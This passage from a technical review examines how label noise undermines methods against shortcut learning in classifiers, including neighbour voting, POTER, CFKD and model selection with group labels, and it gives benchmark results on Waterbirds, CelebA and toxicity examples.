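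Yang and colleagues did not add label noise in these tests. In the example with 1,000 messages, SPARE would put the 45 correctly labelled conflict examples in the same clusters as the 95 mislabelled ones, because the network's early output follows the shortcut for both. The mislabelled examples make those clusters larger, so sampling in inverse proportion to cluster size gives a factor of about 6, which is within the safe range, instead of 19. SPARE can also raise the sampling weights to a power, but squaring them would give a factor of about 38, which is too high.

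### Correcting or discounting wrong labels

Another approach is to correct the labels before looking for conflict examples. Stromberg and colleagues replace each label with a majority vote among the example's nearest neighbours in a trained network's feature space. They then apply RAD, which uses a heavily penalised linear classifier to find likely conflict examples and gives them more weight. The vote works well when each class forms a tight cluster and the label errors are scattered at random.

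POTER, a method from Jo and colleagues, compares the training examples with a small validation set that has correct class and group labels, so it doesn't rely on mistakes. The comparison uses optimal transport, which measures how much one collection of data must change to match another. For each recorded class, the validation examples come mainly from the conflict groups. Each training example gets a score $f_i$, which is high if giving the example more weight would make the training data less like those groups. The example's weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. A landbird labelled "waterbird" tends to look unlike the real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight.

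The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In the first four rows, the network learned its features from clean data, and only the retraining labels contain noise. In the last three, noise affects all of training.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD after neighbour voting | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
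| Reweighting with correct background labels | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| RAD after neighbour voting, noise throughout | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO, noise throughout | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| POTER, noise throughout | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Neighbour voting seemed almost unaffected by noise when the network's features came from clean data, but lost 22 points at 30 per cent noise when they did not. When only the conflict groups had wrong labels, its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1 to 7.5 per cent as the error rate in those groups rose from 10 to 60 per cent. If most of an example's neighbours have wrong labels, the vote spreads the errors instead of correcting them. POTER still reached 78.3 per cent at the 60 per cent error rate. Annotators who misread a dialect are likely to produce this kind of concentrated error, so tests with random noise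 probably make neighbour voting look safer than it is for toxicity data.

POTER's results depend on a small set of reliable labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a reliable set with group labels to weight the examples in a larger, less reliable set. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40 per cent of the larger set's labels were wrong, and mislabelled conflict examples got weights close to zero. When the annotation budget is limited, checking a few hundred examples carefully may therefore be better than labelling thousands quickly.

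General methods for learning from noisy labels may not protect small groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested such methods on images in which one group made up 30 per cent of the data. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy, remained stable for the larger group until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but changed for the smaller group even at low error rates.

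### Adding and editing examples

Collecting more conflict examples weakens the shortcut and, if the new labels are reliable, also reduces the influence of mislabelled examples. In the example with 50 conflict examples and 10 per cent noise, only 32 per cent of the apparent conflict examples are real. Adding 100 carefully labelled conflict examples raises this share to 60 per cent.

Editors can also create conflict examples by changing a message just enough to reverse its label. Suppose the keyword "kill" predicts the label correctly in 900 of 1,000 messages, and editors rewrite a representative 200 of them without adding or removing the word. The keyword is wrong for 180 of the new messages, so its accuracy across all 1,200 falls from 90 to 77 per cent, and its log-odds weight falls from 2.2 to 1.2. Each new message is nearly identical to its original, so the classifier has to learn from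 whatever the editor changed to tell them apart.

The editor's habits can then become new shortcuts. If most edits turn threats into harmless messages by adding "just joking", the classifier may learn to detect that phrase instead of intent. Also, if each new message simply gets the opposite of the original's recorded label, every mislabelled original produces a second mislabelled message.

A classifier may also generalize too narrowly from the added examples, as DeBERTa did from Shire and Kim's harmless security-related prompts. Adding harmless examples with alarming words can also make the classifier miss more attacks. New examples should therefore come from several sources, with at least one source held out for testing.

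Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) automates these edits for images. It edits each image until the classifier's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit has exposed a shortcut, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other remedies. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in each conflict group. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine tests. When the task was to detect smiling and a watermark shortcut matched the label in 98 per cent of images, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3 to 51.2 per cent. Retraining the last layer reached 34.1 per cent, and group DRO reached 4.8 per cent.

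CFKD didn't always help. In one test on tissue images, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent, while group DRO raised it to 75.6. But group DRO needed correct group labels for that result. When the labels came from an automated method that clusters explanations of the network's decisions, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.6 per cent. For four of the nine data sets, the automated labels were too poor to use.

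The comparison also gave CFKD an important advantage, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data and so provided information that the other methods lacked. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images for each of the larger tests. Bender helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

### Making models use different cues

Some methods train several models and penalise them for making the same predictions or relying on the same parts of the input. If one model learns the keyword, the penalty pushes another to use a different feature. This may uncover a signal that ordinary training would miss, but it doesn't show which signal is the intended one.

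A threat filter that uses only the keyword "kill" and one that uses only the five signs of intent disagree on 14.6 per cent of messages, and the intent filter is right in 64 per cent of those cases. Labelling some of the disagreements would therefore favour the intent filter. But if "kill" were right 97 per cent of the time instead of 90, the keyword filter would be right in two thirds of the disagreements, and choosing by accuracy would select the shortcut. To choose the intent filter in that case, someone has to know that the goal is to detect intent and that the keyword may become less reliable later.

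Random label noise makes this choice less certain but doesn't reverse it. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the intent filter still appears right in 61 per cent of the original disagreements. Errors that follow the keyword can reverse the choice. If annotators side with a misleading keyword in more than 22 per cent of the disagreements where the intent filter is right, the keyword filter appears better.

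A good model can also get worse when its reliance is spread across cues, as happened with noisy pretraining in one experiment by Vashisht and colleagues. Losses that keep margins equal carry a different risk. They assume that the intended signal always matches the label, which is false when some labels are wrong.

### Choosing a model and comparing results

Many methods that train without group labels still need them to choose settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 per cent on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues found average losses of 10 to 24 points across all seven methods they tested, and concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

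Tuning can also change which method appears to work. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 47.2 per cent for standard training. Idrissi and colleagues measured 79.7 per cent, which was higher than their result for Just Train Twice. This 32.5-point difference for the same baseline is larger than most improvements that papers report for new methods. Comparisons between results from different papers therefore don't reliably show which remedy is best.

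The benchmarks also contain label noise. Jo and colleagues note that some birds in Waterbirds are mislabelled and that 25 per cent of the labels in the standard coloured-digit data set are wrong by design. Yet robustness tests usually keep the validation labels clean, which may be unrealistic for toxicity or safety data.

Noisy validation labels can make the best model score worse than random guessing. If 5 per cent of the validation data are conflict examples and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier matches only 32 per cent of the recorded labels on apparent conflict examples. Random guessing matches 50 per cent in every group, so selecting by worst-group accuracy would choose it over the perfect classifier. Very small validation sets cause a similar problem. Most of those used by Delzer and Bender had only two images in each conflict group, so a single wrong label would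 reduce a perfect classifier's measured worst-group accuracy to 50 per cent.
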